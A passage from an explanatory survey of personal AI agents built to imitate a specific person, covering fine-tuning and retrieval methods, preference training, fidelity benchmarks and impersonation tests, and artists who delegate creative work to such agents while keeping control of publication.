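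In *2,704 words about the Claybot*, a culture writer describes using about as much text, 200,000 words of his reviews, essays and an unpublished novel. He gave it all to several commercial chatbots and asked them to write like him, without changing any model's weights. At first they produced flattery and strange text that sometimes reused his phrases word for word or kept returning to one anecdote from the novel. He tried at length to write standing instructions for his voice, but failed. One of the chatbots then described him as "holding court, two drinks in". That description improved the drafts, so he raised the number of drinks, until the bot's output read like a breakdown and said that it was not good.

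He succeeded when he simply asked for an essay in the conversation where he had been developing the instructions. The essay was about the experience of being a language model fed on his writing, and he was proud of it. The model still kept a false modesty of its own, "like a thumbprint it couldn't sand off". He tried to extend the essay into a series of five but failed.

The two cases can't show which method is better, because each writer judged their own likeness and the models were very different. They do suggest different weaknesses. Hedley's small model picked up her themes and tone but had little factual knowledge, while the chatbots could build an argument but kept some of their own style.

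### Style and opinions

Guo and colleagues made this comparison in a more controlled way, using the same 7-billion-weight model throughout. One version had an adapter trained on the volunteer's messages. Others left the weights unchanged and used retrieval or a memory system, and the rest combined the adapter with one of these. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked the answers to 30 everyday prompts and 30 questions about opinions by how likely they seemed to be the volunteer's own.

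The adapter alone beat retrieval alone in 61% of comparisons, and the adapter with retrieval beat the adapter alone in 61%. The adapter helped most with small talk, where short, informal phrasing makes a message sound right. Retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. One question was whether the volunteer was more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, and the volunteer had chosen big cities. The model with only an adapter replied that it was a tough question and both had their appeal, then returned the question. The model with an adapter and a memory system replied that small cities were too slow to live in, and the friends ranked this highest among the imitations.

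Automatic scores show the same pattern. A larger share of the fine-tuned model's words appeared in the real answers (16% against 10% for retrieval alone), but retrieval covered more of what the real answers contained (29% against 21%).

The training loss explains this pattern. A person's habits of phrasing appear in nearly every message, so training reinforces each habit thousands of times, while an opinion about cities may appear twice in ten years. Gwern adds that next-word training tends to store a statement in the form in which it appeared, so the model may fail to recall it when a question is worded differently. He suggests training on paraphrases, along with questions and answers about the same statement. A builder who wants both the voice and the views should probably use an adapter for the voice and a searchable record for the views.

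### Preferences and layers

Next-word training treats everything in the record as equally good, including the emails that the person regrets. Preference training uses pairs of drafts for the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In the usual method, direct preference optimization, the loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β[(log P(w) − log P₀(w)) − (log P(l) − log P₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred draft and l the rejected one, P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under a copy frozen before preference training. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pairs count. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred draft becomes twice as likely and the rejected draft half as likely, the bracket is log 4. With β at 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

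An agent that drafts a person's letters collects preference pairs without extra effort. Each time the person rewrites a draft before sending it, the sent version is the preferred one and the agent's draft is the rejected one.

Wei, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AI-native Memory 2.0*, use preference training in Second Me, an open-source personal model from the company Mindverse. The bottom of its three layers is the raw record, which is searchable. The middle layer holds summaries in ordinary language, such as a short biography, important phrases and preference tags. The top layer is a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the user's data. It answers simple requests and passes harder ones to a larger general model, adding information about the user. Second Me thus combines retrieval and fine-tuning, broadly in line with Guo and colleagues' results.

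The preference pairs amounted to about 20% of the main training data. After training on these pairs, the best version's score for answering the user's questions about their own memories rose from 0.91 to 0.96 out of 1. Its score for representing the user to other people, which is the job of a model agent, rose from 0.71 to 0.76. For a weaker version, preference training lowered one of the four scores from 0.87 to 0.83.

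These numbers are weak evidence of likeness. A language model did the scoring, and Wei and colleagues noticed that it favoured longer answers. Language models also wrote the training answers from the user's documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them for the best version. When a user asked what the system saw when it thought of them, the sample answer described "countless quantum glows" and called the user's path an "elegant strange attractor". A model trained on such answers may learn facts about its user, but in DeepSeek's style. The pipeline is also fully automatic, so the user does not choose between drafts. Asking users to choose would have taken more effort but given the model more information about them.

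### Updating the weights as the person works

All these models stop learning when training ends. Gwern considers this one of several problems with today's chatbots and wants training to continue indefinitely. He argues that a prompt mostly helps a model locate something it already learned in its original training, so more examples in the prompt will not help much if it learned nothing resembling the person. Corrections disappear with the conversation, so the model can make the same mistake the next day. He finds that GPT-3 imitated him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, and he blames the later training that gives chatbots their uniform personality.

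Gwern proposes reviving dynamic evaluation, a technique from the 2010s in which the model trains on new text as it arrives. The system would log everything relevant, including commands, drafts, questions and the person's answers, and update its weights from this log. To measure the system's uncertainty, Gwern would train several copies and compare their answers. Where they disagreed, the system would ask the person and train on the reply.

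Learning from every text takes at least three times as much computing as just processing it, because working out the weight changes takes about twice as much as running the model. Gwern suggests that designers plan for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month. Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. He considers this largely solved for large models if the builder mixes in a little old or general text, which adds perhaps 5% to the computing. An adapter would be enough at first, but he expects it to fall behind full fine-tuning as the log grows towards billions of tokens.

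His planned prototype, the "Gwern Branwen Transformer", would start with about a gigabyte of his text, including more than a million chat messages, and a model of under 100 billion weights. He would first check how well it predicted his recent comments. A harder test would be to give it one sentence describing an essay and see whether he could publish the result under his name without heavy revision. He also wants it to answer readers' questions, and he would train it on the answers he accepts or edits. He rates his proposal as only "possible", and his June 2026 revision describes the prototype as an experiment for that summer and reports no results. Few other people have such an archive, but he argues that they may not need one if the system asks good questions, since daily life is repetitive and most records of it add little.

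### How fine-tuned models fail

The studies give no clear minimum amount of text. Two books were enough to adapt GPT-4o to Tulathimutte, while Hedley's first model, trained on 280,000 words, sounded like an encyclopaedia. The size of the base model and the training settings probably explain much of the difference, and Hedley later got a closer match without adding much text. With too little text and too many passes through it (epochs), a model starts to overfit, memorizing its examples instead of learning a pattern from them. Hedley stopped training her third version early to avoid this.

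Even when the imitation is good, memorized passages are a problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues occasionally found the author's own phrases in the output and had to generate it again. The copied text can also come from outside the fine-tuning material. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned models on Murakami's novels alone and got long verbatim passages from books by more than 30 other authors. A model trained on private messages could likewise repeat a friend's exact words in an email to a stranger.

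The base model's habits are harder to get rid of than its vocabulary. Some artists avoid them by training only on their own material. Murray-Browne (2023), in *Adventures in AI Self-Custody*, trained his models on every photo he had taken, every sound he had recorded and his own dancing, which he calls "little data". In his installation *Self Absorbed*, a model links each pose of a visitor's body to generated images and sound, according to highlike's *FILE SÃO PAULO 2025*. The images contain beaches, trees and self-portraits from his teens, and he is not sure whether the work portrays him or the models. Doug Rosman trained a network on more than 30,000 images of himself. According to Machine Vision UiB's *Self-Contained (Artist viewed by machine)*, he chose costumes and movements that made him easier for the system to detect. The network produces humanoid figures that don't follow the rules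 of physics or biology. The musician Holly Herndon told Scientific American that her models sound unique because she makes the training data herself. Writers can't easily do the same, because a few hundred thousand words are far too few to teach a language model English from nothing. A personal text model therefore has to start from other people's writing.

Mistakes in the weights are also hard to correct. In a context-fed agent, the builder can delete a false note or an unwanted letter, and the next prompt will not contain it. After fine-tuning, no single weight holds the letter, so the builder cannot remove it the same way. Hedley's memoir material included her late mother's diaries. She had tagged her texts by genre, and the poetry set contained only her own words, but the tags did not keep the two voices apart. Hedley reports in *Archival bots* that when she asked for a poem, the model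 broke off into an invented, dated entry from her mother's journal. The entry moved her, but such mixing would be a fault in a model used to answer letters.

With low-rank adaptation, the owner can at least start again by discarding the adapter, which restores the original model exactly. This removes everything the model learned about the person, good and bad, so the builder has to train a new adapter on a corrected record. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, that is affordable. An adapter also fits only the model it was trained on, so a new base model means training again. Gwern's log would help in both cases, because it keeps the original texts in order and the owner can retrain from it at any time. It is much less clear whether training can remove one person's words from the weights while leaving the rest intact.

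## How closely the agent matches the person

An agent can match its source person in its answers, its style or its decisions. Suppose a friend asks a woman whether she still eats meat. Her agent matches her answer if it says no when she would say no, even in a stiff paragraph she would never write. It matches her style if the reply reads like one of hers, including her abbreviations, even if the answer is wrong. It matches her decisions if it can predict what she would do in a situation she has never discussed, such as a dinner where the host has cooked lamb specially for her. Agents often do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single likeness score means little unless the reader knows which one it measures.

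The TwinVoice test by Du and colleagues divides likeness more finely, separating what a person says (opinions, remembered facts, reasoning) from how the person says it (word choice, tone, sentence structure). Models read someone's earlier posts or chats and then picked that person's real reply from four candidates, in 5,687 cases from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and eight old novels. Claude Sonnet 4 picked correctly 76.2% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%, where guessing would give 25%. On a smaller set that human judges also tried, the judges' majority vote was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 60%. Writing a reply proved harder than recognizing one. GPT-5's replies averaged 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, with GPT-5 as the judge. The models did best on word choice and opinions and were poor at recalling facts about the person.

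The models did best on the novels, but those results probably overstate how well they match the characters. A language model wrote the three wrong replies for each fictional character, so a model being tested could pick out the novelist's line without knowing the character.

### Normalized accuracy

Any test of answers has to allow for people who contradict themselves. If someone rates their trust in the courts at 4 out of 7 today and at 5 in two weeks, an agent that predicts 5 today has made a mistake that the person makes too. Researchers therefore put the same questions to people twice and measure self-consistency, the share of answers that match. They then divide the agent's accuracy by it:

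normalized accuracy = a / c

Here a is the share of the person's answers that the agent predicts correctly, and c is the person's self-consistency on the same questions.

For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 120 people, kept the 54 who passed quality checks, and had a chatbot interview them about universal health care, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that allow denser housing. The participants also filled in a questionnaire, rating their support for each policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. In the same questionnaire, the researchers then changed one condition at a time and asked again, for example how participants would feel about the cameras if the operators kept the footage for only two days. This gave 1,742 test items, of which 356 concern a person's present beliefs and 1,386 the new situations.

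Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on the new situations, got 68.61% right. On the same situations, participants matched their own earlier answers 85.66% of the time, so the normalized accuracy is 68.61 / 85.66, or about 0.80. Both figures count an answer as a match if it is within one point on the shorter scale or two on the longer one, so a prediction of 6 out of 10 is right for any true answer from 4 to 8. The self-consistency figure covers only 13 participants, whom Li and colleagues kept from the 18 who answered again after two weeks, while the model's score covers all 54. The 95% confidence interval for self-consistency runs from 80.9% to 90.4%, which puts the normalized accuracy between 0.76 and 0.85.

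A normalized accuracy of 0.80 sounds like four fifths of the way to a perfect copy, but the scale does not start at zero. A program that gives everybody the most common answer knows nothing about anyone, and it still gets 58.18% of the new situations right, for a normalized accuracy of 0.68. A stricter measure counts only the part of the distance between this baseline b and the person's self-consistency that the agent covers:

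share of the gap = (a − b) / (c − b)

For the new situations this is (68.61 − 58.18) / (85.66 − 58.18), or 0.38.

An agent can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own earlier answers, although researchers often call this self-consistency a ceiling. If someone answers yes to a question with probability 0.8 on any given day, they match their own earlier answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An agent that always answers yes matches them with probability 0.8, so its normalized accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18. A score of 1 means that the agent predicts the person about as well as the person's earlier answers do.

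### Predicting a change of mind

The interviews in HugAgent helped GPT-4o predict a person's answers to new situations. It predicted 39.83% of the answers with only demographic facts, 63.11% with the person's interview and survey answers, and 39.30% with another participant's interview. So the interview contained something specific to the individual, although 63.11% is only five points better than giving everyone the most common answer.

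Giving models more of an interview did not reliably help with the new situations. Li and colleagues gave models five question-and-answer pairs from each interview, then more, up to the whole transcript. Accuracy on present beliefs rose by about five points, with wide margins of error, but accuracy on new situations stayed within one point of its starting level. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Huxiu's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026) reports a fall from 61.79% to 58.96%. In each of the three topics, the full transcript was the single best length for only two of the 54 people. Participants often gave their decisive reasons early, and later exchanges mostly elaborated on them.

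The models also failed to apply what they learned about a person to other subjects. When GPT-4o predicted someone's reactions on one topic from their interview on another, its accuracy dropped to 44.64%, about the same as random guessing. A friend who knew how someone weighs privacy against safety with cameras would probably have some idea how they feel about other rules.

The models' typical mistake was to predict that people would not change their minds. On the health care questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person would change position only 49.36% of the time, but it got the direction of a change right 88.89% of the time. It could predict that cheaper insurance would make people like a policy more, but not how much cheaper it had to be to change a particular person's position. This is a serious weakness in an agent that negotiates or answers letters, because it would keep defending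 a view that the person it is modelled on would have dropped after hearing new information.

Better models may fix some of this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. But Llama 3.3, an open model released in 2024, scored within about a point of it, so the model's general ability does not seem to be the main obstacle. Some of the questions may be impossible for anyone to answer from an interview. The participants also reported only what they expected to think, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent could predict what they do.

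### A thousand interviews

Park and colleagues tested agents on a much larger group, the 1,052 American adults whose two-hour interviews are described in the section on building. Their main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, agents built from the interviews chose the same answer as their source person 69.4% of the time, and agents built from other survey answers did so 69.3% of the time. Agents built from both reached 72.8%. Agents given only demographic facts got 60.4%, hardly better than the 59.3% from always giving the most common answer. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

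| Test | Agent | Most common answer | Self-consistency | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, present beliefs | 77.6% | 65.8% | 84.8% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, new situations | 68.6% | 58.2% | 85.7% | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Park and colleagues, interview | 69.4% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Park and colleagues, interview and surveys | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

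Earlier versions of the study gave normalized accuracies of 0.83 to 0.86, which other writers still quote.

The agents found some of these answers in the interviews and inferred others. Even after the overlapping questions were removed, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they had no supervisor at work. The interviewees' exact words mattered little. Accuracy fell only to 68.7% when a language model turned the transcripts into bullet points. It was still 67.1% after a random 80% of each transcript was deleted, leaving about 1,300 words. As in HugAgent, a short record gave most of the benefit.

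Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Here the detailed record did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with only demographic facts missed the person's choice by 0.27 on average, and agents with the interview and surveys missed it by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. On average, the agents' choices were closer than the participants' to those of a player who only wants to earn the most. The games were the only part of the test in which people made decisions that cost them money, so they most resemble the choices an agent would face when spending its owner's money. Park and colleagues suggest that people talk about their values in interviews without revealing whether they keep to them when they have an incentive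 not to.

### Nineteen studies and a weak correlation

The least favourable evidence comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and background. To create each person's "digital twin", the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters. Then 1,784 of the people and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how they felt about employers using algorithms to hire.

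Peng and colleagues did not require an exact match. They scored each answer by its distance from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Twins given 500 of the person's answers averaged 0.748, and those given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746. A model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. The 0.002 difference between the two kinds of twin could easily be due to chance.

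They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for the demographic twins. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation among people on a typical question.

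Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because accuracy depends on how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation depends on whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their sense of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, each off by one point. If a fuller record moves the twins' answers to 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the answers now correctly show who feels more in control.

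### How both results can hold

The two projects' results look contradictory partly because they calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study, which reports much higher correlations, compares a person with their agent across many questions, whereas their own study compares many people with their twins on one question. Say the average answers to three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, are 6, 2 and 4. Ann answers 7, 3 and 4, and Ben answers 6, 1 and 5. A program that gives everyone the average answers correlates with Ann at 0.96 and with Ben at 0.94, because nearly everyone scores the first question high and the second low. Across people it has no correlation, because it gives Ann's twin and Ben's twin the same answers.

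Park and colleagues' data show this effect. Agents that knew only demographic facts reproduced people's scores on five personality traits with a correlation of 0.73. But their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as that of a program that gives everyone the average scores.

Arithmetic explains only part of the difference, though. On the General Social Survey, always giving the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and an agent can't reach 72.8% without knowing something about individuals. Park and colleagues also repeated one of the sceptics' tests, in which Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. In the interview study, agents given only demographic facts showed the same pattern, but agents given the interview and surveys agreed with their source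 person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%.

The subject of the questions probably matters more. Questions in the General Social Survey cover fairly settled opinions on subjects that a two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to touch. The 19 studies often used material that participants had never seen, and some varied it from one person to the next. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from answers to a long-running German household survey and tested them on other questions from the same survey. Their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure from the 19 studies on the same kind of measure. This supports the view that a twin does best when the new question resembles those already in its record.

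The language model may explain some of the rest, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their variations raised the correlation above 0.232.

Agents in the two projects went wrong in similar ways. Twins in the 19 studies differed less from one another than people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They knew facts their source people did not and reasoned more correctly, much as the agents in the economic games played more rationally. Twins were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their source people and thought online advertising less intrusive. An agent modelled on one person may therefore make that person sound better informed and fonder of technology than they are. Such an agent can be expected to make a fair guess at what its source person thinks about gun control, but its prediction of how they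 would react to a new proposal will probably be nearer to the reaction of an average person of the same age, income and politics.

### Experts, strangers and friends

To test whether an agent sounds like the person, researchers mostly ask human judges, since survey questions do not measure this. The results depend heavily on how well the judges know the person.

In an early example, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put the same ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and took the model's first four usable answers to each without choosing the best. Then 425 people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20% and Schwitzgebel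 and colleagues had expected 80%. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants scored close to chance at telling the machine's answers from a real philosopher's. The experts knew Dennett from his writing, whereas most people who receive a message from an agent know the source person from conversation.

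Guo and colleagues mixed the volunteer's real replies with the imitations and had both the seven friends and five strangers rank them. The friends had all known the volunteer for at least three years, while the strangers had only read a short profile. The friends put the real replies first more often than any imitation. The strangers did not, and significantly preferred a model with a memory system and no fine-tuning, which the friends found among the least convincing. A developer who tests an agent on strangers could therefore choose the wrong version. A plausible reason for the difference is that the model without fine-tuning writes fuller, more polished replies, which strangers take for good answers but friends recognize as out of character. The test used a small model, one volunteer and single replies, so it provides little evidence about longer conversations.

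*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested machines that imitated 12 people. In three-minute chats, 114 judges talked with either someone they knew or a machine imitating that person, and then said which it was. The table shows how often the judges took each for the real person.

| Who was chatting | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with prompt and memory | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompt and memory | 25% |
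| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The last row shows that judges who expect machines can mistake real people for them. Even the participants' own friends and relatives did so almost three times in ten. The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting is less fair than it looks, because the prompted models saw only one sample of 15 to 38 messages as a guide to style, while the best fine-tuned model had learned from the person's whole usable history. Fine-tuning on only 500 examples gave 25%, level with the best prompted model.

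When the conversation was about the person's life, such as a favourite holiday, judges rated the fine-tuned model's humanness 4.17 out of 7 with the memory system and 3.50 without it. On general subjects, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the memory system lowered the rating from 3.48 to 3.19, because the model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they did not fit.

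Judges reliably caught the models by asking about the present, such as what the weather was like where the other person was or who had played at half-time in the Super Bowl. An agent with access to its owner's calendar, location and the news, as many have in late 2026, would pass some of these checks. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the models stayed in character. People who often texted the person were harder to fool, but even siblings did badly if they rarely texted each other. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties who knew AI well, so a person's parents might be easier to fool than these judges were.

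### The Personal Imitation Game

In IMPersona, a judge sees one chat partner, with no one to compare it to. Wellyanto and colleagues went back to the three players of Alan Turing's original game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two unnamed players. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other is an impersonator, who pretends to be the target. All three know one another. They discuss an assigned emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper. They may not ask personal questions off the topic, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday?" would immediately reveal which player is the target.

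Ten groups of three friends first played without any machine. The interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. People evidently find it hard to recognize a friend from ten minutes of typed conversation when another friend is imitating them. In the group with the closest friendships the interrogators were wrong every time, and in the two next closest groups they were always right. Three groups are too few to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense, since a close friend is better both at spotting an imitation and at producing one.

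Then 20 friends of the lead author played in pairs, without knowing that one of the players was an agent built from his old messages and his descriptions of himself. In some rounds, the agent took his place and a friend impersonated him, and interrogators chose the agent as the real man in 7 of 10. In others, the agent played against the lead author himself, and interrogators chose the lead author in 13 of 20.

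It is tempting to conclude that the machine imitates him better than his friends do and not quite as well as he does himself. That may well be true, but the numbers cannot establish either half of it. If interrogators had simply tossed coins, the probability of 7 or more heads in 10 would be

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.17

where the four numbers count the ways to get 7, 8, 9 and 10 heads. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result the other way gives 0.34. The same calculation for 13 of 20 gives 0.26. By convention, researchers treat a result as distinguishable from chance when this probability is below 0.05, which here would have taken 9 of 10 or 15 of 20. Failing to reach that mark does not show that the interrogators were guessing, either. If friends can really tell the man from his agent 65% of the time, a study would need roughly 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing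 it.

The two kinds of round also differed in ways unrelated to likeness. The topics came in a fixed order, and when the lead author played against his agent, he was answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The interrogators' comments afterwards are more informative than the scores. Five of the seven who chose the agent over the lead author relied on style. Those who identified the agent often complained that the style was overdone, with too many emojis and the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. The agent also did not behave like him. One friend called the players incompetent and got no reply, although the real author "would've pushed back". When New Orleans, the site of a shared bachelor party, came up in the chat, the agent did not react. Six of the 20 participants suspected an AI when the researchers asked them directly.

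Some of these faults may come from the prompt, which told the model to keep to the topic and so would discourage it from starting an argument. But the other tests show the same pattern. Models pick up how a person talks fairly easily, and they are much worse at predicting when that person would object, take charge or change their mind.

### What the tests leave out

All of these tests compare the agent with something real, such as a survey answer, a message or the person in the next chat window. New creative work, such as an essay the writer has not yet written, has no original to compare with. If the writer wrote that essay twice, two weeks apart, nearly every sentence would differ. Self-consistency, the baseline for normalized accuracy, would be close to zero if measured by matching sentences, even though both essays would be entirely the writer's own.

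The Dennett test came nearest, because the answers were new philosophical writing. But they were short replies to someone else's questions, on subjects he had published on for decades. A correct guess showed that readers could recognize him, but not whether a machine's answer contained an idea he would have had next, or one he would have thought worth having.

Likeness to past work can be the wrong thing to measure. If a painter gives up figures for abstraction, an agent that predicts more figures matches the painter's past work but not what the painter does now. The models in HugAgent made the same error on a small scale when they predicted that people would keep their opinions. A high fidelity score may favour an agent that repeats what its source person has already done, which is often the least useful kind for an artist.

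The scores also count all mistakes equally. An agent that gets 73% of survey answers right might be wrong about trivial matters or about the few its owner cares about most, and an average does not show which. The retests came two weeks after the original answers, too soon to show how quickly an agent becomes outdated as its owner changes. The conversations lasted three to ten minutes, so nobody had time to notice the small errors that a colleague or spouse would see build up over months.

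For creative work, a builder could ask the source person to judge. Gwern, for example, plans to ask whether he could publish his model's essay as his own. But a person who knows which text came from the machine may be too harsh or too indulgent. A fairer test would mix the agent's drafts with undated drafts that the person wrote years ago and has forgotten, then ask which they would be willing to finish. If the person chose the agent's drafts about as often as their own, the agent would have passed a test that no survey can replace. But the test would measure what the person would accept, which may differ from what they would have made.

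## Letting the agent work in the person's place

The owner of an agent that only drafts letters stays in charge by reading each one before sending it. Letting the agent work in the owner's place saves time only if the owner gives up some of that checking.

### The working loop

Such jobs go through roughly the same six steps, whether the result is a picture, an email or an answer in a chat.

| Step | What the agent can decide | What the person can still decide |
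|---|---|---|
| Trigger or brief | Whether an event calls for work | The schedule, the brief and its limits |
| Reading recent context | Which notes, messages or news to open | Which files the agent can reach at all |
| Proposal | What to make or say | Whether to go ahead |
| Production | Wording, images, tools | Methods, budget, anything physical |
| Selection | Which versions to keep | Which versions are good enough |
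| Publication | When and where to send the result | Whether anyone else sees it |

A person can make the decisions in the last column each time or once in advance. Approving every email takes time. A standing permission to answer anything about travel dates takes a minute to give, but it covers requests that the person didn't foresee.

In a chat, the last four steps happen almost at once. The agent works out an answer, writes it and sends it within seconds. Nobody compares drafts first, so weak answers go out too, whereas an artist can choose not to show a weak picture.

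### Esherick's year without making art

Kevin Esherick's agent goes through the steps separately, so it is easy to see who decides what. He had the idea in 2023 and announced it in July 2024 in a letter, where he wrote that his aim was "to render myself superfluous". Assis reports that the year formally began when his exhibition at Heft Gallery in New York closed on 14 March 2026.

The agent has his earlier works and the production methods he developed for particular series. It also reads his daily notes and some of his photographs for recent context. In *What Happens When an Artist Stops Making Art for a Year*, he read a few of the notes aloud to Meier. One was an invented word, "spectocracy", for a leader who commands attention through spectacle, and another gave the dimensions of a coffee table. He keeps ideas for artworks in a separate file that the agent cannot open. The agent may build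 on his older work but not on his new ideas. He has promised not to act on those ideas himself until the year is over, which he finds frustrating.

One of the older series is *Sky World*. Esherick made 24 pictures from 2024 news images, using an AI model that turned them into something like video game graphics from around 2000. He collected more source images during 2025, and by his account the agent then decided the series was worth continuing. Every week the agent searches for striking news images, mostly of crises and political spectacle but sometimes of sport, and converts them in the same way. Esherick calls this "completely autonomous", which is a fair description of the weekly work, although he chose the subject and the look.

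He still controls publication. He has shown some of the agent's work and is holding most of it back while he discusses with others how to release it. The agent makes more than he can handle, and he has asked it what to do about the surplus.

The agent's ideas are weakest when it has nothing to respond to. It struggles when Esherick tells it to spend the day thinking of projects, but does much better when he describes an exhibition and explains the brief. For a group show called the AI Psychosis Summit, it proposed homages to other artists taking part. One of them, SHL0MS, is anonymous and plays with the idea that anybody could be SHL0MS. The agent suggested that Esherick hint online that SHL0MS would attend. He did, and at the event he took a photograph and asked SHL0MS to post it. Dozens of visitors wore name tags with the artist's name, and by the end of the night people were convinced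 that SHL0MS had been there.

The idea came from the agent, but people had to carry it out. Esherick, who had stopped making art, helped that evening as his own agent's assistant.

Esherick says that with a well-defined brief, the agent often arrives at exactly the ideas he would have had. He may be overestimating the match, since it is easy to recognize an idea as one's own after somebody else has suggested it. The closed file of art ideas, which records what he thought of while the agent worked without access to it, could provide a better test. If the entries are dated, someone could compare them with what the agent proposed in the same weeks. Tests of creative likeness usually lack such a record of the person's own ideas. The comparison would be imperfect, because he sees the agent's proposals and they may influence what he writes in the file.

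He told Meier that he could never imagine a model writing for him, because he sees the craft of writing as getting from the thought to the words. In his visual art, he cares more about the idea and doesn't mind who carries it out.

### SOLIENNE and its drift

SOLIENNE is an AI agent that Kristi Coronado, a painter and poet, built with her partner Seth Goldstein. She trained it mainly by talking to it, as she explains in Whitewall's *The Drift Is the Point*. From July 2025 she told it about her grief, her teenage years and her work with the dead in morgues and funeral homes. Goldstein built the technical system, which used Claude as its language model.

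The makers describe the record inconsistently. According to one version of SOLIENNE's website, it was born in June 2025 and learned exclusively from Coronado's 46-year life archive. According to another, it was born on 10 November 2025 and learned from an archive of film photographs. The makers' joint site adds the work of the biologist Michael Levin, and Coronado told Estorick (2025), in *A Manifesto for AI Agents*, that she had also trained it on Chicana culture and zines from the 1980s. SOLIENNE runs on Claude, so it did not learn everything from one life, though her conversations probably shaped its subjects and manner.

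At first Coronado used SOLIENNE as a tool. She wrote paragraph-long prompts, it generated images, and she chose among them. Later she gave it fragments such as "Faces dissolving" and left the rest to the agent. She says that the agent designed the booth for its first show, at the Paris Photo fair in November 2025, and that she curated it. They showed 144 black-and-white images generated from her life stories, five large portraits of the agent, and printed manifestos that visitors could take for free.

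The second Paris show, *Rented Gaze*, ran for three days in April 2026 and gave the agent more to do. It wrote a job advertisement for RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people. More than 200 people applied, and the agent selected ten. Each received 50 USDC, a digital dollar, for close-up photographs of their face framed by their hands. The agent then generated a counterpart to each portrait. Visitors could also talk with the agent one at a time in the basement. Goldstein (2026) adds in *What an Agent Wants* that it wrote 514 individual invitations and that 120 people accepted.

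Goldstein's own essays show that the agent had less control than this suggests. In *Bits, Agents, Atoms*, he writes that he "made the final call" when three AI agents he consulted, including SOLIENNE, disagreed about a collector's edition. Elsewhere he writes that the agent overruled him on three prices and on the choice of paper, but it could do so only because he chose to accept its answers. He funded the production and held the keys to the system. The agent published a manifesto every day and needed his authorization to skip one until he built a way for it to do so. Fakewhale's admiring review, *SOLIENNE, RENTED GAZE at Espace Thorigny, Paris*, notes that the manifestos appear without human editing, which may be true, though a person had set the schedule.

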